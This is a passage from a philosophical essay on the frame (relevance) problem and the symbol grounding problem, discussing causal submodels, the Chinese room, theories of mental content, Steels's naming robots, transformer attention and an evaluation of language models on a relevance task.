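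The theory depends on how the specialists judge relevance, which Shanahan and Baars address in a footnote. They suggest that each process could score its own relevance and a central mechanism could select the highest score. An elephant detector can base its score on the shape of an inkblot, but whether tonight's football result is relevant depends on what the person is wondering about. A football specialist would have to detect that a question about beer in a friend's fridge was partly about football, which is the ability that needed explaining. The scores must also be comparable, or a specialist whose scores were always high would take over the workspace. Learning could adjust the scores, but much of the explanation would then depend on how that learning works.

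Shanahan and Baars make a good case that the size of memory isn't the obstacle Fodor thought it was. But the workspace mainly helps answer the question of how a process can be confined to relevant information in a reasonable time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan separates this from the question of how a system can represent what is relevant at all.

### Reasoning with part of a causal model

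Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, consider only knowledge of causes and effects. They assume that a person's causal knowledge is, in effect, a very large graph, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. The causal frame problem is how a person answering a question manages to use only the part of the graph that bears on it. Icard and Goodman propose that the best part to use is the one that minimises:

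`KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)`

P is the set of probabilities the full model gives as its answer, and P* is the set the smaller model gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much accuracy the smaller model loses. The last term is a penalty for using the smaller model, which might be a fixed amount for each variable.

In their example, you see Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be wearing the gloves because she is going cycling, or because she has lost her usual ones:

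```
going cycling ---> has her bicycle
going cycling ---> wearing cycling gloves
lost usual gloves ---> wearing cycling gloves
```

Suppose that each of the two causes is present on half of all days, independently of the other, and always produces its effects. Each effect also has a 5% chance of happening when none of its causes is present. Over 8,000 days, we would expect:

| | Days | Wearing cycling gloves | Wearing them and has her bicycle |
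|---|---|---|---|
| Going cycling, usual gloves lost | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Going cycling, usual gloves not lost | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Not going cycling, usual gloves lost | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 8,000 | 6,100 | 4,105 |

The probability that Mary has her bicycle, given the gloves, is 4,105 out of 6,100, or 0.673. If you leave out the possibility that she lost her usual gloves, you will expect cycling gloves on the 4,000 cycling days and on only 200 others, and a bicycle on 4,010 of those 4,200 days, which gives a probability of 0.955. The difference between the two answers is 0.594 bits, so leaving out that possibility is worthwhile only if including it would take more than that.

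These numbers are close to the worst case. Icard and Goodman tried millions of combinations of probabilities for the same graph, and the average loss was only 0.060 bits. The smaller model can also lead to better guesses. Suppose you guess by imagining one case, drawn at random according to your model. With the numbers above, you would be right about 56% of the time using the full model and 66% using the smaller one. The smaller model does better because it exaggerates the probability of a bicycle, which was already the more likely answer.

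In experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, people predicting an effect from one cause tended to ignore other possible causes, but people reasoning back from an effect to its cause took the others into account. Icard and Goodman calculate that ignoring the other causes loses 0.357 bits on average in prediction and 0.916 in diagnosis, if the effect has a 5% chance of happening by itself. So people seemed to ignore other causes in the task where doing so loses less.

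The fit is not very close, however. The explanation works only if people reason more exactly than by imagining a single case, because for someone who decides that way, ignoring other causes does more harm in prediction. Fernbach and Rehder also found that people ignored other causes even when this led to badly wrong answers. Two studies from 2014 cast doubt on the pattern itself. In one, people did take other causes into account when making predictions. In the other, Cummins argued that people had taken the question to be how likely the effect was if only the named cause were present.

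A more basic objection is that the formula compares the smaller model with the full one, so anyone who could work out the loss would already have done the reasoning they were trying to avoid. Icard and Goodman acknowledge taking a "god's eye" point of view, and leave open how a mind finds the right submodel when it needs one.

Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, propose a method that doesn't require seeing the whole causal graph. The reasoner starts from the variable in question and works backward, retrieving its direct causes, then their causes. After each step, it calculates the highest and lowest answers that the rest of the graph could still produce, and it can stop once these limits are good enough. This requires knowing which variables come earlier than others, so the method stores a rough time with each one.

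They test this on a case with an infinite history. Put in terms of Icard and Goodman's weather example, the question is whether air pressure will be high tomorrow, given that every day up to today has been sunny. Pressure stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and the sky matches the pressure with probability 0.8. The limits on the probability of high pressure are then:

| Steps back | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
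|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

After three steps, high pressure is the better bet whatever happened earlier, so the reasoner can ignore the rest of the infinite past.

This answers the question of when to stop, at least for causal questions. But the method needs a graph that already has the right variables and arrows. Each step retrieves all the direct causes of a variable, and an event like a car failing to start may have hundreds. The method also could not have found Newton's connection between falling objects and the planets, because nobody's graph contained it yet.

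### Relevance and staying alive

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues proposed a theory of relevance realization in 2012. They compare relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, and no property is common to everything that is relevant. They therefore try to explain how a creature keeps adjusting to its situation. In their theory, it does so mainly by balancing opposed strategies, such as focusing attention and spreading it, or using what has worked and trying something new. A cook who watched only the sauce would miss smoke from the oven, but one who kept checking everything would burn the sauce. The balance between the strategies changes with the cook's goals and success.

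Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including Vervaeke, extend the theory to all living things in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They point out that a cell continually produces itself. Its enzymes make the cell's components, including more enzymes, and its membrane maintains the conditions the enzymes need. If this stops, the cell dies. Staying alive is therefore a goal that nobody outside the cell has given it, and things matter to the cell because they help or hinder its survival. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Each action changes its surroundings, and so changes what matters to it next.

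Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could fully capture this process:

1. An organism's surroundings have indefinitely many features that might matter, and nobody can list them in advance.
2. An algorithm can work only on a problem that somebody has already defined in fixed terms.
3. Using a second algorithm to define the problem for the first only raises the same difficulty again, and so on without end.
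4. Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.
5. So they can't be doing it by algorithm alone.

The third premise resembles Dreyfus's regress of contexts, but Jaeger and colleagues apply it to bacteria as well as people. They also cite in support the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that computation can never completely capture a system that produces itself. They accept that a program could imitate or approximate what organisms do.

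A defender of computation can reply, as to Dreyfus, that the regress may end in responses the system didn't have to choose. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's responses, for example, as habits that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. If evolution can give a bacterium its starting point, training could presumably give a program one. Jaeger and colleagues would object that the program's goals would still come from outside, and that only something that can perish has reasons of its own. They may be right, but their objection is about whether anything matters to the machine, and a chess program finds the relevant moves without caring about winning.

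The argument from incompleteness also has a gap. Even if every program leaves out something about a living cell, the missing part need not be what enables the cell to find what is relevant. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes a similar reply about consciousness. It accepts part of what critics such as the philosopher John Searle say about labels that an observer imposes on a machine, but argues that ruling out computation in general requires a further premise. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), by contrast, defends an account of consciousness based on self-maintaining physical processes, but concedes that decades of such criticism have not yet decisively shifted the field.

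One can also accept the theory of relevance realization without accepting that relevance realization can't be computed. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the 2012 theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information, so that a reasoner can find the parts that matter to its task. Jaeger and colleagues could call this imitation, but an imitation that found the right information would be enough for someone building a robot.

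### The bomb on the wagon

R1 already knew where the bomb was but didn't connect this with its plan, so a mechanism that only retrieved stored facts would not have saved it.

On Sperber and Wilson's account, a ticking bomb would get the robot's attention and bring up what it knows about bombs. The robot would combine this knowledge with its plan and quickly conclude that the bomb will come along, the battery will blow up and the plan is useless. The thought about the colour of the walls would lead to no useful conclusions, so the robot would drop it. All this depends on the ticking, and if the bomb were a silent box with a small label, the robot might well do what R1 did.

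The workspace would broadcast the robot's plan to pull the wagon to all the specialists. A specialist that tracks which objects rest on which could respond that the bomb is on the wagon, and another that deals with danger could then respond to that. But the second response can occur only if the first wins the competition to be broadcast. The first response is competing with a report that the wheels will squeak, and the theory does not explain why it should score higher.

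The outcome of the causal method depends on the question the robot asks. If it asks whether the battery will leave the room, it will trace the causes back to pulling the wagon and never reach the bomb. If it asks whether the battery will still be in one piece in ten minutes, explosions are among the causes to check, and they lead back to the bomb and the wagon. Until the robot knows where the bomb will be, the limits on its answer will stay far apart, so it has a reason to keep tracing causes. It will never consider the colour of the walls, which has no effect on the battery.

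Jaeger and colleagues could explain why a living creature would ask the better question, since an animal that needed the battery to survive would care what happened to it outside the room. But needing to survive isn't enough to find the answer. A mouse sitting on the wagon would stay there even though its life was at risk, because it has no evolved or learned knowledge of bombs.

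## How symbols could refer to things in the world

Solving the relevance problem would not solve the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain what makes a symbol refer to a particular thing. Suppose that a robot like R1 could always find the relevant statement in time. As soon as it planned to pull out the wagon, it would retrieve the statement that the bomb was on it and change the plan. It would behave in exactly the same way if the designer renamed `bomb` as `G1073`, so its ability to find the statement doesn't explain why the token refers to bombs, rather than to bricks or nothing at all.

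### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer's symbols have no meaning of their own is a response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can tell without being told that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could answer questions about such unstated details by using a script about restaurants, and some people held that it literally understood the stories.

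Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. The people outside call these a script, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know this. He has rules in English for choosing which characters to hand back, and the rules identify characters only by their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that any of them are about hamburgers. A computer running the program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

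In 1984 Searle gave the argument three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols according to their shapes is not enough to produce contents.
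4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. He denies only that a machine could think just because it ran the right program. He regards brains as machines that think, and he allows that people might one day build another kind.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so the reply would imply that stomachs understand things too.

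Searle's first answer assumes that if something inside him understood Chinese, he would too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block reject this assumption and compare the case to two people sharing one head. Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese what the speaker had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast. This objection seems right, so Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it. But so far the only evidence that something does is the quality of the answers.

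The robot reply is more relevant to reference. It proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to real hamburgers. Searle observes that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines doing the computer's work inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but to him they are just more characters. Fodor replied in 1980 that this shows only that a man passing characters along is the wrong kind of causal connection. Some other kind might give the symbols meaning, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which.

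### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's 1990 paper made a similar point using a dictionary. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defined Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard, but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. But if you had to learn Chinese this way as your first language, each definition would only lead you to more marks you didn't understand. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program was in the same position as the first-language learner. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents his problem as a criticism of logical approaches to meaning.

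Harnad accepted Searle's case against pure symbol systems but was more hopeful about a solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which raises a version of Harnad's question about language models, points out that his criticism was also narrower. Searle's argument applies to neural networks as well as symbolic AI, while Harnad thought neural networks could supply what symbols lacked.

Stevan Harnad proposed building symbols on two non-symbolic layers. The first consists of sensory copies, such as an internal copy of the shape a horse projects onto the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't recognise an animal as a horse, because the copies of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another.

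The second layer consists of learned categories. Each keeps only the features that reliably distinguish, say, horses from the things the system might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about the names. The system can then use the name `horse` as a symbol, and combine it with others:

`zebra = horse & stripes`

Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could use the description "a horse with stripes" to identify a zebra the first time they saw one. So only the basic symbols need a direct connection to the senses, and the rest get their meaning from the basic ones. *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* gives the example of an encyclopedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The encyclopedia would be almost useless on its own, but a short text in both Linear A and English could be enough to make all of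 it readable. The reader's knowledge of English supplies the meaning in that example, whereas Harnad's proposal requires a causal connection between the symbols and the world.

### A horse on a dark night

Harnad granted that a sensory copy of a horse doesn't mean "horse", any more than the image in a camera does. It isn't obvious that a detector's response means "horse" either. Philosophers have tried to explain what gives an internal state its content, and a standard test of their theories is whether they can account for mistakes. If someone sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow", a theory has to explain why the thought is about cows, and therefore false.

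The simplest causal theory is that a mental state means whatever causes it. But a horse on a dark night can cause the same state that cows cause. The state would then mean "cow or horse on a dark night", so someone who mistook the horse for a cow would be having a true thought. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The lecture notes *PHL471* conclude that a causal connection alone doesn't explain how representations can be right or wrong.

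The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain misrepresentation using information and learning. On his account, a state carries information about cows if it reliably occurs only when a cow is there. When a child learns to recognise cows, such a state acquires the function of indicating them. If a horse later triggers it on a dark night, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow. But a horse on a dark night would also have triggered the state during the learning period, had one been around, so perhaps the state never indicated only cows. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't explain how misrepresentation is possible.

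Fodor's own theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls asymmetric dependency, doesn't rely on a learning period. Horses cause "cow" thoughts on dark nights only because cows cause them. If cows stopped causing these thoughts, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause them if horses stopped. On Fodor's theory, this is why the thoughts are about cows. A machine with a camera and a good enough detector could meet conditions like Dretske's or Fodor's, although Dretske's theory also requires a history of learning.

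Ruth Millikan's theory explains meaning in terms of biological function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping helped earlier hearts to survive and spread. Similarly, the mechanisms that use an internal state exist because they succeeded in a particular way in the past, and the state means whatever had to be present for that success. If the actions guided by "cow" thoughts have generally succeeded because there was a cow, the thought means "cow", no matter how often people mistake other things for cows in the dark.

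However, function doesn't always determine a single meaning. A frog snaps at small dark things, most of which are flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the frog's eye may have evolved to detect black dots, since snapping at those also gets the frog its flies. On Millikan's theory, a machine would need a history in which its states survived because of what they corresponded to. Training might provide one, since it keeps the settings that work. But an exact copy of a trained robot that formed by accident would have no such history, so on this theory its states would mean nothing, even though it behaved identically.

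According to the third theory, a thought's meaning depends on its role in inference. This thought means "cow" because the thinker expects the animal to moo and perhaps to have horns. The thought is false because the horse won't moo and has no horns. Dennett's view that an idea means "cookie" only if it interacts with other ideas in the right way is a version of this theory. On this theory, a machine would need only to draw the right inferences, which a purely symbolic program could do. But "moo" and "horns" need meanings too, and if they get them only from further inferences, symbols are again defined only by other symbols, as in the Chinese dictionary. Some of the inferences must therefore be connected to perception and action.

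A combination of these theories looks more promising than any one of them. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, objects that informational and biological theories don't make content precise enough. A thought about cows has the same relation to "cow stages", brief slices of a cow's existence, as it has to cows. Inference can help, because someone thinking about cows counts Monday's cow and Tuesday's as one animal, whereas they are two different stages.

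### Robots that invented their own words

Some roboticists thought they could make more progress on grounding by building machines. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) calls a symbol grounded if its user has an effective method for deciding which objects it applies to, such as a classifier that works on camera data. In this sense, Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s, since it could find a big pyramid in the next room when told to. But its designers had written its methods for recognizing objects. Robots that learn from labelled examples still need a person to choose the examples and supply the words. Steels therefore wanted robots to develop their own categories and words.

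In his colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One robot, the speaker, chooses a sample and tries to find a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then utters its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado", if it has none. The hearer interprets the word and points to a sample. If this is the wrong one, the hearer uses the feedback to guess what the word meant. After a success, both robots strengthen the connection they used between word and category and weaken competing connections. After a failure, they weaken the connection they used.

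Steels reported on a population of 20 agents that began with no words or colour categories. As they played, they settled on a shared vocabulary and came to succeed almost every time. Agents that only practised telling the samples apart also learned to do so, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. So naming things for each other had made the agents' categories more alike. Steels argued that the agents had generated their own meanings, connected them to the world through their sensors and agreed on symbols for them, without a human supplying either. He concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved.

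Taddeo and Floridi had already set a much stricter standard in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Under it, a machine may have sensors, algorithms and other abilities, but nobody may build meanings into it or supply them from outside. They call this the zero semantical commitment condition and argue that all eight proposals they review fail it.

One of these involved Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT. A trainer shows Kismet a green object, says "green" and then hides the object. Kismet gets to see it again by looking for it and making a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi object that the trainer has supplied the connection between the word and the object. They also doubt that Kismet has learned a colour word, since it might be using "green" as a name for that one object, as someone might call a black dog Blackie. They think Harnad's proposal fails too, because a person has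 to label the network's examples or give it built-in biases and check what it has learned.

They also criticise an earlier version of the guessing game by Paul Vogt because it assumes that each robot's symbols already mean something to it. They remark that learning Chinese from a dictionary gets no easier when several people use the same one. Steels's experiment avoids part of this objection because his agents form their categories as they play. But people designed the game and decided what counted as winning. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asks for whom the robots' success is a success. He grants that the robots partly model what language does, but adds that a model of lactation "does not produce milk".

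However, Müller also thinks that no system could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Taddeo and Floridi later proposed that the symbols of a machine without goals could get their first meanings from internal states that correspond to the machine's actions. Müller answers that without goals, the machine can't succeed or fail at anything, so it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and that if it does have goals, they were built in or came from outside.

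Taddeo and Floridi's condition seems too strict as a test of whether a symbol means something. Children are born with biases and learn words from adults who already know them, but nobody concludes that the children's words are meaningless. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they are asking how meaning could arise where there was none, and that we can't assume a machine has a child's abilities. That is a reasonable question, but a robot's symbols might be meaningful even if its designers had helped.

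Steels solved the smaller problem of how a group of machines can develop a shared colour vocabulary without being given one. He set aside words such as "serendipity", which cannot be grounded in camera images. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi thinks research is most needed on the step from labelling things to relating symbols to one another.

### Solving one problem without the other

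If R1D1 had perfect sensors and an error-free detector for each of its basic symbols, then on a causal theory its token `bomb` would mean "bomb". But R1D1 could still be deducing irrelevant facts when the bomb went off. The sensors might even make the problem worse by giving it more facts to reason from. So on this kind of theory, a system can have grounded symbols without being able to find what is relevant.

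Searle's room looks like the opposite case. Whoever wrote the rules had to make sure that a question about the hamburger would lead to the man's anger and not to his clothes. The replies are apt, but Searle denies that following the rules produces any understanding. Dennett objected that the room would be far too slow to count as intelligent, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that a slow system can still think. Their dispute matters little here, because Searle would also deny that a fast computer following the same rules understood.

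This second case is less secure than the first because it assumes both that Searle is right about understanding and that someone could write a rule book that always led to an apt reply. The relevance problem makes the second assumption doubtful. A program that proves theorems in arithmetic is a better example. It has to find the few useful steps among endless useless ones, although it deals with nothing that a camera could detect. Harnad (2001) makes a similar point about induction in *Re*, an email about the frame problem. He distinguishes induction from symbol grounding because the problem of induction already arises among symbols alone.

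A more general reason to keep the problems apart is that what a belief is about might also make no difference to what the brain does with it. The course notes *Robot Intentionality V* explain Dretske's comparison of a person to a vending machine, which responds to properties of a coin such as its size and weight, but not to its value. On Millikan's theory, a trained robot and its accidental copy differ in whether their states mean anything, but they would find the same facts relevant. Dretske replies that meaning can matter during learning, when a state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates. That could explain why the trained robot has useful wiring, but the copy has the same wiring and can use it just as well.

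### Knowing what a bomb bears on

Harnad nevertheless thought that the problems were connected. In his 1993 commentary, he argued that a frame problem shows up when a program does something that doesn't fit our interpretation of its symbols. For example, a program that seems to know all about a room may behave as if everything in it ceases to exist when someone leaves. People had credited the program with understanding rooms because it handled a few cases correctly. Adding more sentences to the program only postpones the next surprise, so Harnad wanted to ground its symbols in a robot's ability to recognise, handle and talk about things as well as people do.

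His warning against reading too much into a program's symbols is sound. But a program with successor state axioms can prove without any sensors that the furniture is still there, so his argument doesn't work for the logical frame problem. It isn't much more convincing for the relevance problem. A robot that could deal with the world as well as people do would already have solved that problem, so its success would not show that grounding was responsible.

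A better argument is that knowing what a bomb is includes knowing that it can destroy whatever is near it. On Dennett's view of meaning, R1's token `bomb` was a poor candidate for meaning "bomb", and a camera that could recognise bombs would not have changed that. But a system can understand what a symbol means without making the important connections every time. A distracted person who lights a match near petrol still knows what petrol is. With more time, R1D1 would have drawn the right conclusion about the bomb. Meaning seems to require the ability to make such connections, but solving the relevance problem also requires making them when they are needed.

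The problems are also connected because a system needs some way of deciding which categories to form. Steels counts a feature as meaningful only if it is relevant to what someone is doing. The colour of a mushroom is meaningful, for example, if it shows whether the mushroom is poisonous. His robots will learn fine distinctions between blues if all the samples on the table are blue, because they need those distinctions to win the game. Michael Mayo, whose proposal Taddeo and Floridi also reviewed, points out that there are effectively infinitely many ways to divide up continuous sensory data, and that a machine can't find the best one without some bias. He suggested using the machine's task as the bias. Harnad's horse detector needs something similar, since the features it should keep depend on which other animals it has to tell apart from horses. A robot that develops its own symbols therefore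 has to solve part of the relevance problem first, unless its designers do this for it by choosing the game.

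## What learned systems do about change and relevance

Steels's robots formed their categories by playing a game that people had chosen for them. A language model forms its categories by learning to predict text and then training on particular tasks. It ends up with whatever distinctions helped it predict well, without anyone having to write them down.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the first stage of training a language model, the desired output is the next word of an existing text. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the late twentieth-century proponents of such networks aimed to replace formal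 rules of inference and sentence-like representations.

R1's database had a separate entry stating that the bomb was on the wagon, but a trained network usually has no separate entry for each thing it has learned. Its knowledge that water flows downhill depends on many weights that also contribute to other knowledge, so there is no list of sentences to search. The network also has no frame axioms. If someone in a story carries a cup with a spoon in it to the table, a good model will predict that the spoon is on the table, because that fits the patterns in the text it learned from. It may also get this wrong, since nothing in the network guarantees the prediction as a proof would.

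A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so new information about the current situation has to arrive as text. STRIPS deleted `at(cup, cupboard)` when the robot moved the cup. A language model's text still contains the old statement, with the new one further down, and the model has to rely on the later one. For a language model, then, part of keeping track of change is finding which statements still apply.

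### How attention works

Language models select relevant information mainly through a mechanism called attention. Vaswani and colleagues made it the basis of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention updates the vector for one token using information from the others.

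Suppose the text begins "The bomb was on the wagon in the room. The robot pulled it", and the network is processing "it". The network uses its learned weights to compute a new vector, called a query, from the vector for "it", and two more, a key and a value, from the vector for each token in the text so far. The query represents roughly what information from the other tokens is relevant to "it", a key represents what information its token can provide, and a value is the information passed on from that token.

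The network multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the results. It divides the total by the square root of the length of the key, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. Then it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

`weight of token i = exp(score i) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n))`

Here `exp(x)` is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For all the tokens together, the usual formula is:

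`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V`

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying Q by Kᵀ compares every query with every key.

Take vectors of four numbers, and let the query for "it" be (2, 2, 0, 0). With three other tokens and some invented keys and values, the calculation is:

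| Token | Key | Query × key | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wagon | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 | (10, 0) |
| bomb | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | (0, 10) |
| room | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | (5, 5) |

(The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The weighted sum of the values is about (9.4, 0.6), which is close to the value for "wagon". The network adds information from this sum to the vector for "it", so that vector carries information about the wagon into the later stages.

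A real model does this many times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys, and repeats the process through dozens of layers. An earlier layer may already have added to the vector for "wagon" the information that the wagon carried a bomb. A later layer can then add this information to the vector for "it" along with information about the wagon, making the connection that R1 missed.

### Relevance inside the text and outside it

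Attention compares each token with every earlier one, relevant or not, so a text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion. Some models save work by skipping some of these pairs. Comparing all of a program's beliefs in pairs seemed hopeless in the discussion about Fodor, but chips can now make billions of simple comparisons very quickly. R2D1 was slow because it derived each implication before labelling it irrelevant. Attention only scores tokens that are already in the text, so the length of the text determines how much work this takes.

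Irrelevant tokens still take weight away from relevant ones. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of 4 and a thousand others each have a score of 0. The relevant token gets a weight of 54.6 divided by 1,054.6, or about 0.05, and the irrelevant ones share the other 95%. To get back to 0.94, its score would have to be about 9.7. The necessary score grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens, so training can compensate for them in considerably long texts, but the model has to learn to produce the larger gap between scores.

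Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token takes a predictable amount of computation, but the model has to determine when to stop. Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Training can give a model a habit of stopping by rewarding it for stopping at a good point, but this doesn't provide a rule for when to stop.

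The larger difficulty is that attention only works on the text supplied. A company's files or a year of someone's email may be far too long to include, so some other process has to choose which parts to include. A common method represents each stored passage as a vector and supplies the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. If you ask whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, this method may well find his shopping list but probably won't find the result of tonight's football game, which is relevant only because of how he celebrates.

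A model can also write its own search terms, which is an advance on the search engine that needed somebody to type "banana" and "mandolin". A model given text about your friend's habits may search for the game, because its training connected teams, winning and drinking. But if nothing in the text or the weights suggests the game, the model won't search for it, however good the search engine is.

### Do networks inherit the problem?

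Some philosophers expected networks to have the same trouble as symbolic programs. In the 1990s, supporters of networks had claimed that the frame problem was unsolvable for classical cognitive science but easy for networks. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined a version of this claim based on intrinsic representations, whose own structure produces the right consequences without added rules. In a scale model of R1's room, for example, pulling a toy wagon also moves the toy bomb sitting on it.

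A network's distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing, looked as though they might work this way. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such representations could encode and process large amounts of complex, structured information. Networks had represented structured information in small demonstrations, but it was questionable whether these would scale up. Haselager and Van Rappard concluded that the frame problem was "no less serious" for networks than for classical theories.

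This doubt rested on an argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts must be built from parts, like sentences, because anyone who can think one thing can also think related things. For example, somebody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that networks, which had no such symbol structures, could not be the right account of the mind at the level of thought.

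The prediction about scale has not held up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formal proof consists of an enormous number of statements that must fit together exactly, or the checking program will reject it, so whatever representations the models use are adequate for a large amount of complexly structured information. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the models may have learned to build something like symbol structures inside the network, and that they also write symbols down and work from them. That is possible, but the network would then have acquired those structures through training, which Haselager and Van Rappard doubted could happen on a realistic scale.

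Another part of their argument doesn't depend on scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their paper and a 2010 paper by Samuels for the view that the problem also arises for networks. In his later chapter on classical models, Samuels says the difficulty arises because relevance depends on a thinker's other beliefs and intentions. That dependence is the same whether or not the thinker stores sentences.

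Neural networks still have to work out what a change affects and which information is relevant. They may not face the same difficulty as symbolic programs, since much of that difficulty came from programmers having to write rules for relevance in advance. Testing is needed to establish how well networks identify what is relevant and what has changed.

### Ten facts on the way to the library

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), the independent researcher Shoko Oka tried to test language models directly on the relevance problem. Oka asked models to act as a guide in a city where ten things are going on. For example, there is an old café on the street, a light car has broken down, children are playing in a square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late and the mimosas are in bloom. A visitor wants to go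 to the library. The model has to sort the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, and suggest a way to go.

The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the visitor wants to catch a train to a museum after the library. The café and the late trains had little bearing on the original trip, but now they matter. This is a good feature of the test, because a model that always treats the same kinds of fact as relevant should do badly.

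Oka gave the prompt to 12 models, one of them in two versions, which made 13 conditions. Each had five trials in separate sessions. The answers could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, including the choice of relevant information and the response to the news, for a maximum of 60. The average scores were:

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
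| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi 3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 |

The four large commercial models did far better than the small ones, several of which often gave no usable answer. Further training to follow instructions raised the 3B Llama model's average from 5.4 to 27.8 but didn't help the 1B version. When the windows of a distant building started flashing, even ChatGPT 4o was inconsistent, ignoring them in some trials and taking them into account in others. This seems forgivable, since a person might do either.

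The scores are weak evidence. ChatGPT 4o assigned all of them, including its own, and Oka acknowledges that no one compared its ratings with human ratings. Oka hid the models' names from it but showed it each model's five answers together, so the five scores are not independent. The compressed version of Phi 3 scored nine points lower than the original, although Oka describes the content of their answers as identical on the surface. The prompt also contains no map, so the answers cannot be checked against a correct route.

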